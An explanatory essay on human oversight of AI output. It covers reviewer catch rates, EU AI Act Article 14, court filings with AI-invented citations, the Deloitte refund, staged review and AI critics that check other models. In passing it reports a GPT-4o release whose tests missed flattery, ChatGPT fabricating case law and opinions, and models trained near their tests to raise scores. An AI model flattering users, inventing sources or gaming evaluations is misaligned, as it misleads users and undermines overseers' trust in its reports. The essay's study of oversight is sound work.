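### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that effective overseers need the power to change what the system does, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that suit the role. In practice, the nurse needs knowledge, time, independence and authority.

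A reviewer needs information about the case as well as training. A draft that recommends ibuprofen may be fine for most patients but dangerous for someone on blood thinners, so a nurse reviewing it has to see the patient's record. Reviewers' skills can also fade. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people stay competent to oversee a system through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them that practice.

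Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*).

An independent reviewer can disagree with the model without being penalised. A clinic that judges its nurses by how many replies they approve per hour penalises every objection they raise. A reviewer also has authority if their objections affect what happens. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway.

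### How many errors a reviewer catches

Even a reviewer who has all of this will miss some wrong drafts and flag some good ones. Suppose the nurse catches 60% of the wrong drafts and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Of the 20 wrong drafts, the nurse catches 12 and misses 8. The nurse also flags 49 of the 980 good drafts, so only 12 of the 61 flags, about one in five, are right.

Now suppose the clinic switches to a better model that gets only 2 drafts in 1,000 wrong, and the nurse works exactly as before.

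| Per 1,000 drafts | 20 wrong | 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 12 | 1.2 |
| Errors sent to patients | 8 | 0.8 |
| Good drafts flagged | 49 | 50 |
| Flags that are right | about 1 in 5 | about 1 in 40 |
| Hours of reading per error caught | 4 | 42 |

Patients are much better off with the new model. But the nurse's job has become discouraging, because nearly every flag is a false alarm and the nurse catches only one error per working week. Someone in that position may well start to read faster and flag less.

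Good experimental evidence shows that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools among overlapping objects, much as an airport screener looks for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

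A better model can still leave fewer errors uncaught, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues measured, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 tools if there were 500 to find, and 3 if there were 10. If the number of wrong drafts at the clinic halved from 20 to 10, the nurse's catch rate would have to drop from 60% to 20% to leave the same 8 errors uncaught. Because the experiments used pictures and untrained volunteers, they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size for a nurse reading text.

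A better model probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining errors are harder to spot. Long periods without trouble also make people inattentive. The Parliament Magazine describes the death of Elaine Herzberg, who in 2018 became the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to become complacent, and it alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision.

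Adding a person to an AI system can make the results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled it when it was right. So a reviewer is most useful when they have information that the model lacks.

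### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of regulated products, as well as AI used in sensitive areas such as education, recruitment, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Most everyday chatbot use falls outside the category.

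The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article defines as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output;
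- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

The article prohibits anyone from acting on a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The EU or a member state can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

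For other systems, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each output. It covers the reviewer's knowledge and authority fairly well but leaves out workload, so a provider could comply fully and still sell its system to an organisation that gives each reviewer ten seconds per case.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the Act's duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias. As far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They find that the duty falls on the provider, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer"). Psychological research traces automation bias partly to the system's design and partly to the reviewer's motivation and working conditions, which the provider doesn't control. The Act separately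 requires deployers to choose competent overseers.

The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that a reviewer relied too much on a system, a regulator would usually need to know what the right decision was, and for many decisions nobody can establish that. Awareness also may not change reviewers' behavior much, since the warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment didn't lower people's trust. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the latest research on automation bias, and they ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it.

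Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for systems in the sensitive areas on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it that summer. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in those areas and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

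One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* says that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

### Green's critique and the replies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies require. Second, as a result, a policy that promises human oversight lets a government adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm without fixing it. The official's approval of the output then creates a false sense of security, and the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility for the harm.

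Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the tool.

One reply is that imperfect oversight is still worth something, since the nurse who lets 8 errors through has also protected 12 patients. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* similarly regards oversight as a necessary safeguard, while accepting that current ideas of it rest on problematic assumptions about human judgement and what reviewers can know. This answers the claim that oversight is useless, but not Green's point about legitimacy. If the clinic bought a model with 20 errors in 1,000 only because a nurse would check the drafts, and would otherwise have bought nothing, the nurse's presence has led to the 8 errors that got through.

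A more constructive reply is to improve the oversight and measure it. The Parliament Magazine argues that the law should require tests of human oversight. A clinic could run such a test by secretly adding 50 known errors to the nurse's queue. If the nurse caught 30, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. Planting errors would also make them more frequent, which might keep the nurse alert. However, the planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own mistakes, and someone has to make sure that no planted error reaches a patient.

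Green asks for something close to this, since he wants evidence before adoption. But under his proposal, public approval happens once and doesn't cover later changes to the model, which a developer can make overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o and xAI did with Grok's instructions. His evidence also comes mostly from tools such as risk scores, which show the reviewer a number. A reviewer of generated text can at least compare its claims with a source, if they have the time.

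### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers can fail to catch invented citations, even though they are trained to check them, they sign what they file, and courts can punish them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that they stood by the cases when the court and the other side questioned them, and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

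By 23 November 2026, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, had identified 2,334 cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations in legal filings (Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of them involve people representing themselves, so the total is not a count of professional failures (Hicks (2026), *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

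Some recent cases do involve professionals. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor in England relied on a case that didn't exist. Two High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes a £16 million dispute between two oil companies in which a barrister based an argument on an invented ruling. In another case, a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's statement from interview transcripts and asked for the "most tear-jerking" version. The judges in that case said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

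Lawyers sometimes fail to correct AI errors even when they already know about the problem. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes lawyers for an American campaign group who had to correct a brief containing fake cases and filed a new version with more of them. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained of fabricated quotations and invented legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted to revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a correction the next day. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

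The Delaware brief shows why some errors are more likely to survive review. Anyone can check in a court database whether a cited case exists, but someone has to read the decision to find out whether the brief describes it correctly. Hicks also mentions arguments that subtly hurt the client, which only a person who understands the client's position is likely to notice. Specialised legal research tools, which search real court records, don't remove the need for this work. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33% in such tools.

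### The Deloitte refund

Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the federal Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. The government paid about 440,000 Australian dollars for the report and published it in July 2025. In October the Associated Press reported that the firm would refund the last instalment because the report cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system. The department said the substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

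Neither the firm nor the department caught the errors before publication. Chris Rudge, a welfare law expert at the University of Sydney, caught them afterward. He noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject that seemed outside her field. Rudge knew enough to spot the problem immediately, and he had no stake in the report.

### What these cases cannot show

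A case enters Charlotin's database only after somebody has noticed the error, a court has addressed it in a decision, and Charlotin has found the decision. He says the database doesn't cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court. We therefore can't determine from its 2,334 cases what share of AI-assisted filings contain errors. Nor can we determine how often lawyers catch such errors before filing, because a lawyer who deletes a fake case from a draft leaves no public record.

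Counts also depend on what they include. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026 by searching published judgments. Barrister Matthew Lee's list for the whole United Kingdom reached 100 in October, but it covers several years and includes suspected cases (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Even the trend is hard to interpret. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. He may well be right, since cases are falling while lawyers' use of AI is rising. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

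But the count would also fall if errors became harder to notice. Suppose 1,000 filings in one quarter contain invented or misdescribed cases and courts expose 40% of them, for a count of 400. If 1,200 filings contain such errors in the next quarter, but the errors are subtler and courts expose only 30% of the filings, the count drops to 360 even though faulty filings have increased.

Courts are also unusually good at exposing mistakes, because the opposing side gains from finding them. Most consultants' reports and office memos have no opposing side to look for errors. The Deloitte report is a single example, so it doesn't show how common such errors are in that kind of work.

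### Sampling that loosens in stages

An organisation can begin by approving every output and relax the checks as evidence builds up. A Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026 takes this approach, letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

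If the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). After 500 prescriptions without a mistake, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. These figures assume that the physician notices every error. If the physician notices only 60% of them, like the nurse, the limits rise to about 5% and 1%.

That may be good enough for acne creams, because a mistake will seldom do lasting damage. But 500 patients would be far too few for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. The approach also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones and that the model stays the same, so the pilot should return to the first stage after a model update. The pilot has only just begun, so it has no results yet on whether the staging works.

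### Group-level audits

A reviewer who reads one decision at a time can't see bias. Detecting it requires an audit that compares decisions across groups, such as the test with paired CVs.

To compare groups in real decisions, the auditor has to know who belongs to which group, but European privacy law restricts the use of data such as ethnicity and health. Providers of high-risk systems could already process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. Regulation 2026/1744 extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, with safeguards and only where strictly necessary.

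Unless auditors test a system before launch, they find unequal treatment only after it has affected people. An audit doesn't show which applicants would have received a different decision if the system had treated everyone equally. Auditors must also choose a standard of fairness before they start.

### AI-assisted review

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, so it might make up for the nurse's lapses. If it also catches 60% of errors, and its misses are unrelated to the nurse's, the two together catch 84%, and about 3 of the 20 wrong drafts reach patients instead of 8. But if the AI misses the same drafts as the nurse, all 8 still reach patients.

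The main question is therefore how far the misses overlap. AI judges often prefer a better-written answer to a corrected one, and their blind spots are related to those of the models they check. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had one model judge pairs of answers in which only one fixed an error. It picked the right answer 88% of the time for errors it could repair without help, but 72% for errors it could repair only with a user's feedback. A clinic that checks its drafts with the model that wrote them should expect to miss more errors than the 84% figure suggests. Using a different model would probably help somewhat, but models trained on similar text may share mistakes too.

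Results are more encouraging when people and AI work together. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise code that another model had written. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. Reviewers who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

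The strongest evidence comes from medicine, where the targets are rare and the reviewers are experts. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women (Hernström et al., 2025), software scored each X-ray for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked. This approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual practice of two readers for every image. False alarms barely increased, and the radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The software was an image classifier trained for one task, and later tests could establish whether a woman had cancer. Reviewing free text for any kind of error is a much less well-defined task.

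Some checks are simple enough to automate. A program can look up every case cited in a brief and list those that don't exist. Charlotin offers tools for checking citations, as does Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project. This leaves the lawyer more time to read the decisions that do exist. In mathematics, a proof checker can do nearly all of the checking.

### Tests that block a release

A developer can also test a model before anyone uses it and refuse to launch it if it fails. This protects every user and doesn't depend on a reader staying alert. To show with 95% confidence that a model errs in fewer than 1% of cases, the developer needs about 300 test cases without an error. To show that it errs in fewer than 0.1%, they need about 3,000. That is a lot of work, but the developer only has to do it for each version, not for every output.

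A pre-release test covers only the faults somebody thought to include, and it helps only if someone is willing to act on the result. The tests before the GPT-4o launch, for instance, did not check for flattery. A developer may also train a model on cases too similar to the test, which raises the score without fixing the behaviour elsewhere. Pre-release tests therefore work best for faults the developer can define precisely, and the model must be monitored after release to find the others.

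### Where each output still deserves a reader

Palmer, in *The red flag for AI?*, argues that reviewing every decision in advance is disproportionate. He would keep advance review for a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual, where a human reviewer can hear from that individual and change the outcome. The nurse's figures roughly support this. Suppose the nurse's time costs $1 a minute, so each draft costs $3 to read, and every flag leads to a 20-minute second look. If 20 in 1,000 drafts are wrong, the review pays for itself when the average error does more than about $350 of damage. If only 2 in 1,000 are wrong, the average error must do more than about $3,350 of damage.

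A wrong dose of a blood thinner can easily do much more harm than a wrong opening time. A later audit or sample can't help a patient who has already taken the dose, so approval in advance is the only form of review that protects that patient. People may also have other reasons to want a human decision. Someone facing deportation may want to be able to argue with a person who can be persuaded, even if that person makes no fewer mistakes than the software.

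Expertise matters as much as severity, since a reviewer who knows less than the model may only add errors. The clinic could send the 50 drafts a week that mention doses to a pharmacist and check a sample of the rest. If those 50 drafts contain 10 of the 20 errors, a pharmacist who catches 90% of them stops 9. Even at ten minutes a draft, this takes a little over 8 hours, whereas the nurse needs 50 hours to stop 12. This approach works only if the clinic can identify the dangerous drafts beforehand, and some errors will still turn up in replies that looked harmless.
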